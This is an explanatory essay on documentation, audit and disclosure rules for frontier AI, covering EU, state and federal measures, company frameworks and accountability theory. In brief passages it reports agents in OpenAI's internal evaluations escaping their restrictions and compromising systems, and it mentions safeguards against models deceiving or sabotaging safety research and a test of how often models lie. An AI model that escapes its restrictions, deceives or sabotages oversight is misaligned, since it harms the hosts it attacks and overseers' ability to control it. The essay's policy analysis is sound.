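# Documentation and audit requirements in AI accountability: whether they support judgement or displace it

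## What accountability requires and what AI developers must now record

Documentation and audit requirements in artificial intelligence (AI) are laws, contracts and public promises that commit developers to record how they built and tested a system, publish part of that record and, in some cases, let outsiders check it. They are most demanding for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because the few companies that build these models hold most of the evidence about them. In the United States these practices were almost entirely voluntary until 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws, a bill is before Congress, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

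Some people think the paperwork gives colleagues, critics and regulators something definite to hold a company to. Others think it pushes out professional judgement and mostly protects the company that produces it. Still others think its effect depends on how each requirement is designed.

Suppose a team is about to release a model that, in testing, gave usable help with a dangerous request in 4 out of 300 attempts. The safety lead and the product manager discuss the result, agree that a filter on the model's answers will catch such cases, and approve the release. They may leave only their memories and some scattered chat messages, or they may leave a dated page with the test result, their reason for trusting the filter, and their names. Six months later, somebody gets around the filter. A colleague who has the page can ask why 4 failures in 300 seemed tolerable, and whether anyone had tried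 to beat the filter before release. If there is no page, the colleague can still ask, but the answer will be a reconstruction by people who now know how things turned out. It is harder to say whether the page would have improved the decision itself. Having to write it might have made them think more carefully, or they might have written whatever would look good later.

### Actor, forum and consequence

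Much of the research on accountability starts from a definition that the political scientist Mark Bovens published in 2007. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum may be a regulator, a court, a board, professional peers or the public. It can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

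In practice, some of these parts can easily be present without the others. A company's board may receive the page about the filter but lack the expertise to question it. A journalist may have excellent questions but not have the page. A regulator may have both the page and the expertise but no power to act on what it finds.

Bovens's definition of accountability includes the possibility of consequences. Without that possibility, the company could publish the page, answer every question about the four failures, concede that nobody had tested the filter properly, and carry on as before without losing money, customers, staff or standing. The public would have learned something, but the managers would have the same reasons as before to approve the next model without proper checks. Answerability of this kind is worth having, and some scholars call it accountability, but the forum's judgement does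 not affect what the actor does next. A regulator that could impose a penalty, but hears good reasons and imposes none, has still held the company to account. A penalty imposed without a chance to explain also falls short, because outsiders learn little from it about what went wrong.

Accountability is formal where the forum can apply a legal or contractual sanction, such as a fine or the loss of a licence. Informal accountability relies on unwritten expectations, reputation and pressure from peers or the public. An engineer who has to defend a release to colleagues she respects is informally accountable, and she may well mind that more than a fine her employer would hardly notice. The distinction depends on the sanction and has little to do with how official a document looks. For years AI companies published long, carefully laid-out reports on their models when no law required them to, and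 a thin report risked only their reputation.

### The documents and their readers

A record about a system describes how people built and approved it, including where the training data came from, what the tests found and who signed off. Engineers and managers write it, preferably at the time. The people deciding on release read it first, and later so does whoever has to work out why they decided as they did. A record from a system is a log that the software produces automatically as it runs, listing the request, the tools used, the answer and the time. Operators read logs to decide whether to stop or repair a system, and investigators read them to work out where a fault lay. A log can show that a filter failed at 2:07 but not why two managers trusted it.

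A schema is a fixed set of fields that a record or report must contain. A legislature, a standards body or the company itself draws it up so that readers can compare releases and decide which to examine more closely. How much this helps depends on the fields. California's frontier AI law, whose full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), has a short schema for every new frontier model: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A developer could fill in all seven honestly and give a critic almost nothing to dispute. Larger developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, which contain claims that a critic can dispute.

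A model card is a developer's published report on a model's uses, test results, limits and risks. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. Companies tend to call the report a system card when it also covers the safeguards and software around the model. Customers read these cards to decide whether a model suits their purpose, and outside researchers and journalists read them to decide what to test or ask about.

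A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer or operator writes it for whoever decides whether to permit that use, which in older industries such as offshore oil is a regulator and in AI is usually the company's own leadership. A risk report is broader and gives the developer's assessment of the risks its models pose and of how well its safeguards work. Executives and directors, and increasingly governments, read it to decide whether those safeguards are good enough to continue with.

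An audit is an examination of an organisation or system against stated criteria by someone other than those who did the work. The auditor writes the report, and a board, a regulator or the public uses it to decide how far to believe the developer's own documents. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, treats auditing as one of several overlapping kinds of outside assessment. Its explainer, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), says that outside assessment can offer fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise than internal review. It also acknowledges that assessors still find it notoriously hard to build tests that measure what they want to measure. Depending on the criteria, an auditor can check whether a company kept its promises or whether those promises were adequate. A company that promised very little may easily pass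 the first kind of audit.

### Requirements in December 2026, and the EU's AI Act

The instruments now in play differ in legal force, in readership and in whether anyone outside the company examines the documents.

| Instrument | Binding? | Who sees the documents | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, but postponed | National authorities, on request | None before sale for most uses; an accredited body for some |
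| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes; the code of practice is optional | The EU's AI Office; firms building on the model; the public for a training-data summary | The AI Office; under the code, outside evaluators for the riskiest models |
| California SB 53 | Yes | The public, with redactions; a state office for confidential summaries | None required |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | The public and the state | A state oversight office |
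| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | The public, including audit results | Annual independent audit |
| FRONTIER Act | No, a bill in committee | The public, with redactions; federal and some state officials | Annual audit; also a licensed verifier for the largest developers |
| White House accord | No | A board committee; the public for a roadmap | An external auditor whom the company hires |

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by risk and requires the most documentation for uses it classes as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. In an argument that bears directly on records, the Commission says rules are needed because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so a rejected applicant may be unable to show that it was unfair.

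Article 11 of the regulation, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market and to keep the documentation up to date. An annex lists the required contents, which include the system's purpose and design, the origin of its training data, the arrangements for human oversight, the risk management process, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The signed test report is close to the page that the two managers might have written. Article 12 requires the system to be capable of logging events automatically throughout its life. Providers must keep the documentation for ten years and the logs for at least six months. National authorities can demand both, but the public sees neither. For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own conformity. An accredited outside body assesses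 some biometric systems and AI inside products, such as medical devices, that already need outside certification. The EU postponed these high-risk duties in 2026, so companies are mostly still preparing for them.

The EU AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model and give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. They must also provide a version written for firms that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

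The code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into particular documents. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties themselves are mandatory. A developer that signs the safety chapter sends the AI Office a framework for managing severe risks, and then a report on each model explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. It also commits to using independent evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is larger. No American measure on frontier AI ties its fines to a company's size in this way.

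### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It focuses narrowly on "catastrophic risk," which GovBuddy's text defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The law does not cover unfair hiring tools, a standard concern in Europe.

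A large developer must publish and follow a framework of written procedures for assessing and managing these risks. With each new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report, including a summary of its risk assessment results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if one poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can read the framework and the transparency reports, except for what the developer redacts to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. Incident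 reports and the internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests.

The law does not require anyone outside the company to check any of this. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, but a statement that it rarely uses them would seem to satisfy the wording, as would a transparency report recording that none took part. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, presents the design as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to choose their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify the claims. The verification is much less developed in the statute than the trust. The emergency office must review developers' incident reports, but no clause obliges it to review their quarterly risk summaries or expressly empowers it to question a developer about them. In Bovens's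 terms, California has secured an account and a possible consequence, but rather little questioning.

The penalty is also small. Only the state Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the companies that build the best-known models. A developer violates the law if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Promises that used to rest on reputation alone are now legal duties, which gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to promise less. The main check on this is that a developer must publish its justification within 30 days of any material change to the framework.

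Employee reports are the statute's only source of information that the company does not write itself. Employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks may report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who raised the concern every month, and report to officers and directors every quarter.

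New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, similarly requires developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents. Under the terms she announced, developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would handle oversight and assessment. Her announcement did not mention a compulsory private audit.

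Illinois went further in 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. The act requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results, as *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* reports. It was published by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that had some input into the bill's language. The rest of the act is much like California's, with a published framework, transparency reports and summaries of risk assessments.

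The Transparency Coalition describes two other measures, both in California, that aim to establish a body of AI auditors. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for independent verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. California will therefore regulate who may audit AI, but SB 53 still does not require frontier developers to commission an audit. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme, which could reach its legislature as a bill in early 2027.

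### The FRONTIER Act

The federal proposal would replace much of this. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026. It was referred to committee the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) entry lists no later action. OpenAI has backed the audit provision, the first federal mandate of that kind it has supported, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

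The bill has three tiers. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would publish machine-readable transparency reports and report safety incidents. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also publish a framework, follow it, and pay for an annual audit. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and over $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also retain an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed private body.

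Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the auditor and the verifier would do different jobs. The annual auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework, explains any material deviations and assesses internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, though the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The verifier judges whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is much harder to judge than compliance, and it is not obvious that anyone knows how to do it in a way that two competent verifiers would agree on. The bill leaves the methods to the applicants for licences, who must submit them for approval,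 and to later regulations. Federal minimum requirements for the frameworks would also keep a developer from passing its compliance audit with a framework that commits it to nothing.

The auditor and the verifiers would both see unredacted material, though the developer could make the auditor read it on the premises and restrict note-taking. Verifiers would report at least every six months to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the company could not officially see a draft first and negotiate over it. The public would get a summary of the annual audit and a redacted copy within 30 days. The bill is less clear about what the government would get. One clause sends the Under Secretary the redacted audit report, but another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

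The bill's enforcement provisions are tougher than California's. Fines would run to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, and state attorneys general could sue as well as the federal one. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-sponsor. In exchange, the bill would pre-empt new state obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute this clause targets.

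### The White House accord

While the bill is pending, the most immediate deadlines come from a document with no legal force. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using "super intelligence" as his preferred term for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI; later reports name SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in its place. The companies accepted four layers of control over frontier models: technical safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The arrangement is best described as "morally binding", a phrase from the headline of the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,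 more bluntly summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published some after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim for a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the five dated commitments covers publishing what they find. Oddly, the deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the internal standards, which are presumably among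 the things they would audit against.

A company that misses these dates breaks no federal law, so for now any sanction is informal and depends on whether the White House, the press and the companies' own staff care enough to object. State law may provide some enforcement. A large developer whose published SB 53 framework commits it to using its new auditor would have to do so or face action by California's Attorney General. A developer that falsely announced it had hired an auditor might breach the ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

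## The case that informal accountability depends on formal records

If a company breaks its promises under the White House accord, employees, journalists, investors and campaign groups can embarrass it, leave it or withhold their money, but they first need to know what it promised and what it did. On one view, informal accountability depends on written records, because without them only insiders can tell that something has gone wrong.

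The page about the filter shows how this might work. Suppose the safety lead wrote on it that her team would try to beat the filter within a month of release. The page preserves that promise even if people later remember the meeting differently. It has two names on it, so a colleague knows whom to ask, and neither manager can easily say that the other decided. An engineer who has never met them can see that the month is up and nobody has run the test. If the page includes a junior tester's objection, her manager cannot later claim that she kept quiet.

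The weakest part of this case is the claim that records protect the tester. *Living Accountability* (Romzek, 2015) gives the shunning of whistleblowers by their colleagues as an example of an informal sanction. A record proving the tester right will not stop her colleagues from shunning her, and could make things worse if it names her. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes named decision records. An outside supervisor would keep the names of people who challenged a decision, while the public would learn only whether anyone had.

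### Unwritten rules and the people who know them

A well-known argument for writing rules down comes from the American women's movement of the early 1970s. Many of its groups had rejected leaders and formal procedures as a source of domination. Freeman (1972), in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, argued that these groups had acquired a structure anyway. Friends who talked between meetings formed an inner circle, and members outside it did not know how the group made its decisions. It was easier to join the circle with plenty of free time or, in some cities, a husband in the New Left, since such men often had the mailing lists and contacts. Freeman wrote that "structurelessness becomes a way of masking power". The group had no way to remove the inner circle's power because it had never granted it.

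Freeman thought written rules would give everyone else a way to challenge these friendships, though she did not expect the rules to dissolve them. Women had already pressed other organisations to formalise how they chose people, which made it harder for male networks to discriminate but did not stop them. Her essay draws on experience in one movement and is mostly about rules for making decisions, with little on recording those decisions. Her reasoning still applies to a company, where an employee who does not know who can approve a release will struggle to object to the right person.

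She also argued that a group can manage without formal structure only if its task is narrow, its members are few and similar, they communicate constantly, and their skills overlap enough that nobody is indispensable. She put the limit at about five people, or 10 to 15 if they work in overlapping subgroups. A start-up might meet these conditions for its first year, but a company with hundreds of specialised staff does not.

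In *Informal Accountability in Multisector Service Delivery Collaborations*, Romzek, LeRoux and colleagues (2014) studied county children's services in three American states, where several agencies have to work together. They found shared norms, informal rewards and sanctions, and deliberate relationship-building, along with some tension between these and the formal system. This counts slightly against the claim that informal accountability always needs a document, because caseworkers who deal with each other every week can learn who is unreliable without consulting records.

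Members of the public have no such dealings with the people who approve an AI model. They are more like voters, for whom, Romzek remarks, accountability without information about performance is "a hollow concept". Supporters sometimes overstate the claim that informal accountability depends on formal records. It applies to strangers, but colleagues can often hold each other to account from memory.

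Ted Baker, who chairs the Health Services Safety Investigations Body in England, argues that formal arrangements shape the behaviour of insiders too. In *Culture follows structure* (2026), he observes that major inquiries into patient safety have called for a change of culture for thirty years, yet the same failures have recurred. He thinks staff who keep quiet are responding rationally to their surroundings, and that they will speak up once it is clear who is responsible for each risk and someone acts on what they report. He points to aviation, where an airline cannot operate without a system for naming responsible senior people, looking for hazards, checking that the controls work and encouraging honest reporting.

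Baker visited hundreds of health service organisations as chief inspector of hospitals, and his article relies on that experience and gives no figures. He also uses "structure" to mean much more than records. He warns that when poor results may bring sanctions, organisations manage the data, and their accounts of what happened become performances for the people scrutinising them. He would let staff discuss early warning signs in a protected setting and reserve formal accountability for more serious signals. If he is right, a company that had to publish every internal doubt might soon record fewer of them.

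### Records designed for someone else to question

Two papers, from 2020 and 2021, set out much of this reasoning for AI. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) object that outside auditors tend to arrive after a system has already harmed someone, and can usually test only its outputs. They propose that a team of employees audit each product before launch. The team would work out what the product is for and whom it might harm, map who is building it, collect the existing documents, test the system, compare the results with the company's declared principles, and agree on repairs.

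Each stage produces documents, which together form what Raji and colleagues call a "transparency trail". The map records what each person contributed, so that later investigators know whom to contact. All the documents go into a design history file, an idea borrowed from the medical device industry, where manufacturers are legally required to document every stage of design.

One of the paper's two invented examples is a seemingly harmless photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The paperwork shows that about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under, and it lists autistic customers and people from cultures with different habits of smiling among those the booth is likely to fail. These records give a reviewer specific questions to ask the engineers before launch. The other example is software to screen for child abuse, where the same process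 might end with the company cancelling the project. Because both cases are invented, they illustrate how an audit would run but are not evidence that it makes products better. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and that an audit can turn into reputation management.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) bases its approach on English administrative law. A judge reviewing a public body's decision usually asks whether the official considered the relevant facts, ignored irrelevant ones and avoided any appearance of bias, rather than whether the decision was right. The paper argues that automated decisions should be "reviewable" in a similar way. If software refuses someone a loan, a reviewer can look at why the lender wanted the software, which factors its designers selected, what data went in and what the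 employee did with the output, perhaps without needing to understand how the model works internally. The reviewer needs records of what people actually did, since daily practice tends to depart from the written procedure.

Cobbe and colleagues wanted organisations to record information that was accurate, relevant to the likely reader, proportionate, and presented so that the reader could understand it, rather than to record everything. A company can bury a problem in ten thousand pages, deliberately or by accident. Gaps are also risky, because an incomplete record may mislead readers about where the fault lies.

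### Google and the late model card

Published documents let experts dispute a company's technical reasoning, as in an outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case. The loudest public complaints have been about broken promises.

Google, where most of Raji's co-authors had worked, made Gemini 2.5 Pro available free of charge on 25 March 2025 without a model card. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the company considered the model an "experimental" release. Reporters could compare this explanation with an earlier written commitment. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it was a public release even though Google called it experimental.

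Google published a short model card about three weeks after the release and a longer one, with details of specific evaluations, on 28 April. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking commitments it had made at an international summit in 2024 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

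The complaints may have led Google to publish sooner, though it might have published anyway once the experimental phase was over. The companies at the summit had agreed to report publicly on what their models could do but had not said when, so Google could argue that a late report kept the promise.

A similar dispute followed in February 2026, when Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its own framework, Google had promised new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Gallagher describes the company's response in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, and then that it had carried out additional ones. A week later it released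 a new model with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

### OpenAI and the meaning of its framework

The Midas Project based its complaint against OpenAI on a law, SB 53, which had just made companies' published frameworks binding. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classed as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* this rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI announced in the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it was activating the safeguards associated with the rating, but Gallagher found an acknowledgement on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

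OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and called the framework's wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said it had meant the extra safeguards to apply only if a model could also work alone for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found that this one could not. It conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

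The complaint does not appear to have changed the release. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Because the framework was published, people outside the company could find the exact words in dispute and judge OpenAI's reading of them. But, as Gallagher notes, no independent body could settle the question before OpenAI released the model.

Critics returned to the same framework in July, after agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations had escaped their restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model seemed to meet the framework's definition of "critical" cyber capability, a level that requires safeguards before development can continue, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. The incident also shows why insiders need more than a log. Rosenbacke and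 colleagues report that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

### Anthropic and the dropped pause

In February 2026, Anthropic publicly dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In remarks to TIME that Gallagher quotes, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

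Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Gallagher considers Anthropic's case the most important recent one because current laws do not stop a company from weakening its own commitments. The old policy let critics point to exactly what Anthropic had given up, but they could not enforce the policy because it was not legally binding.

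### Pressure without power

Considerable public pressure achieved little in these cases. Google published late, and the other two companies explained their conduct but did not change it. Kun (2025) gives reason to expect this in *Can AI be Accountable?*. Like Bovens, he makes sanctions part of accountability, and he warns that powerful companies may simply refuse to be held to account. Makers of network equipment submit to outside testing because nobody will buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that works with only some devices, but he sees no comparable pressure on AI companies from customers or the law. His main historical example is Magna Carta, where the barons of 1215 had soldiers to back the king's written obligations.

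A record can fail even where the power to punish exists. Romzek describes remote workers at the US patent office who repeatedly lied about their hours. Supervisors found evidence of fraud and asked for a review of employee records, but top officials refused. Those who favour records largely accept this limitation. Cobbe and colleagues write that transparency has limited effect without real mechanisms of control, and Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar point about decision records.

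It would be worse if publication made companies promise less, and there is some evidence that it does. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI had loosened its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high" risk model with suitable precautions, and even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar.

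Strict promises can also distort the assessments they depend on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. xAI's 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later, by Gallagher's account, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the limit did not apply to it. A later model scored 49%, which may mean that xAI had made it more honest or that the company had aimed for a score below the limit.

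However, outsiders know about these retreats only because the companies had published their promises. A manager can drop a private intention without telling anyone, but critics could compare OpenAI's old and new frameworks, and California's SB 53 now requires a published justification for any material change. Publication was probably not the main cause of every retreat, since OpenAI rewrote its framework months before SB 53 became law and Kaplan blamed competitors. Companies also sometimes promise more. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access.

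None of this explains away the thinness of the framework Anthropic wrote specifically for the law. Gallagher concludes that someone other than the companies should set the standards, as an independent board overseen by a federal regulator does for American accounting. A minimum standard would set the least a company could promise.

The reply is weaker where companies respond by recording less. Anyone can compare two versions of a published framework, but nobody outside the company will notice that its managers decided not to write a memo. Whistleblowers may sometimes reveal the gap. Otherwise, outsiders will find it only if the law requires the company to keep the record and an inspector asks to see it.

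## The case that paperwork displaces judgement and protects institutions

Suppose the company that wrote one page about its filter decides that a page is too casual and replaces it with a sixty-question form. The safety lead spends two days filling it in, when she had planned to spend them trying to get round the filter. This is crowding out, in which the effort of satisfying a requirement replaces safety work or professional judgement. At another company, a compliance officer who has never seen the test results fills in the same form from a template in twenty minutes. When a reporter or a judge asks about the filter, the company produces the form. This is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the visible features of a requirement without changing what it does.

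People often combine the complaint that paperwork displaces judgement with the complaint that it protects institutions, since both are about useless paperwork. But a shorter form would address only the first. Cutting it to ten questions would give the safety lead most of her two days back, while the compliance officer would just finish sooner.

### The audit explosion

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made the best-known argument about crowding out in *The Audit Explosion*, a 1994 pamphlet, and in a later book, *The Audit Society*. Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. An auditor who visits a hospital for a week cannot watch every operation and may not know enough about surgery to judge one. She can examine the hospital's own system for checking quality, including its written procedures and signed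 forms. Power called this the "control of control". It makes auditing practical, but only if the hospital has such a system and the system produces records that an outsider can follow.

Power thought an organisation could respond to audits in two ways. Staff could change the work itself so that it produces the evidence auditors want, which he called colonisation. At an AI company, testers might replace open-ended attempts to break a model with standard tests that yield a score. Research on "accountability capture" covers such changes. In the second response, decoupling, managers create a separate layer of paperwork, often with its own staff, that satisfies auditors without changing the work. A British inquiry found something close to this in the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire and crashed in 2006. A decoupled layer can waste a lot of effort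 and also mislead outsiders, so one organisation can suffer from crowding out and symbolic compliance at once.

Power also noticed that failed audits rarely damage faith in auditing. If a company collapses soon after a clean audit, people usually blame that auditor and call for stricter audits.

### O'Neill on accountability and trust

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) examined the effects on British public services of what Power had called the "audit explosion". She reported doctors' complaints that compulsory record-keeping left them less time to listen to patients. Police procedures for preparing cases had become so demanding that officers prepared fewer of them and brought fewer criminals to court. Staff were compiling evidence to protect themselves against complaints, including far-fetched ones, and she warned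 of "defensive medicine, defensive teaching and defensive policing".

She also thought that, although governments published league tables in the public's name, professionals were really answering to regulators, government departments and funders. These bodies chose indicators that were easy to measure, and people responded to them sensibly. A school could improve its results by choosing an exam board with easier papers, and a hospital could shorten its waiting list by concentrating on the procedures that reduced it fastest.

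O'Neill gave no figures for the police or the doctors. She argued more generally that public trust should have revived if the new system was working, and surveys suggested it had not. Yet earlier in the same lectures she had argued that surveys are poor evidence about trust, because people who say they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations. It was fair to judge the reformers by their own standard, but doing so tells us little about whether doctors and police officers were doing their jobs worse.

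Her account of what makes trust reasonable is more useful. She thought people place trust well when they can trace a claim to a particular source and check it. She also thought professionals should account for themselves to someone with the time and experience to assess the evidence. She called this "intelligent accountability", and doubted that wholly standardised reports would help. The signed page about the filter does well by these standards, and California's seven-field report does badly.

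### Safety work and the safety of work

Safety researchers have had a similar argument about rules. In a two-part review published in 2013, Andrew Hale and David Borys sorted the research into two models. In the first, experts write rules in advance to cover the work as completely as possible, and managers treat any departure as a violation to be suppressed. In the second, rules are local and provisional, the experienced workers are the experts, and much of their skill lies in adapting rules to situations the rule-writers did not foresee. If a deckhand skips a step in a mooring procedure, a manager who holds the first view will discipline him, while one who holds the second will ask whether the step made sense in that weather.

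Hale and Borys saw strengths in both models. They recommended that companies keep written rules but involve users in writing them, watch how people apply them, and change or scrap those that do not work. They thought auditors were pushing companies away from this approach. Auditors like written procedures because they are easy to check, so companies have a strong incentive to write long manuals, and an audit that looks only at documents will miss differences between the manual and how people do the job.

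Drew Rae and David Provan named the two sides of this gap in 2019. "Safety work" is whatever an organisation does in the name of safety, such as inspections, risk assessments and briefings. The "safety of work" is whether people come to harm doing the job. Some safety work, such as fitting a guard to a saw, obviously protects people. But a lot of it reassures managers, or shows clients and regulators that the company takes safety seriously. A company may need it for those reasons even if it never prevents an accident, which helps to explain why apparently pointless procedures survive.

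In an earlier paper, from 2018, Rae, Provan and two colleagues used the term "safety clutter" for safety work that piles up without making operations safer. Clutter may come from duplication, such as collecting the same information on two forms, from applying a procedure to people whose work does not carry the risk, or from spelling out a task in more detail than it needs. It accumulates because adding a procedure is much easier than removing one. A manager who introduces a checklist after an accident looks responsible, but if she abolishes one and an accident follows, people will blame her whether or not the checklist would have helped.

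AI developers have not had these requirements long enough to build up much clutter, but a company that has to satisfy the EU, California, New York and Illinois could end up writing four accounts of the same tests.

### Auditism on Norwegian ships and fish farms

Kristine Størkersen, a Norwegian safety researcher, coined the word "auditism" for a condition in which the idea of audits shapes how people organise, carry out and talk about their work. Most of her evidence comes from interviews in shipping and fish farming. The rules there let each company design a safety management system to suit its own operations, but the system also has to satisfy an auditor who does not know the ship, and these aims often conflict. Because the rules do not specify how much documentation is enough, managers who fear blame write procedures for everything, and many companies buy a standard system that is guaranteed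 to pass but does not fit their vessels. One chief officer compared this to bringing apples to school to please the teacher while going hungry yourself. A cargo ship's captain said of reports and audits, "We answer what we know our parents want to hear."

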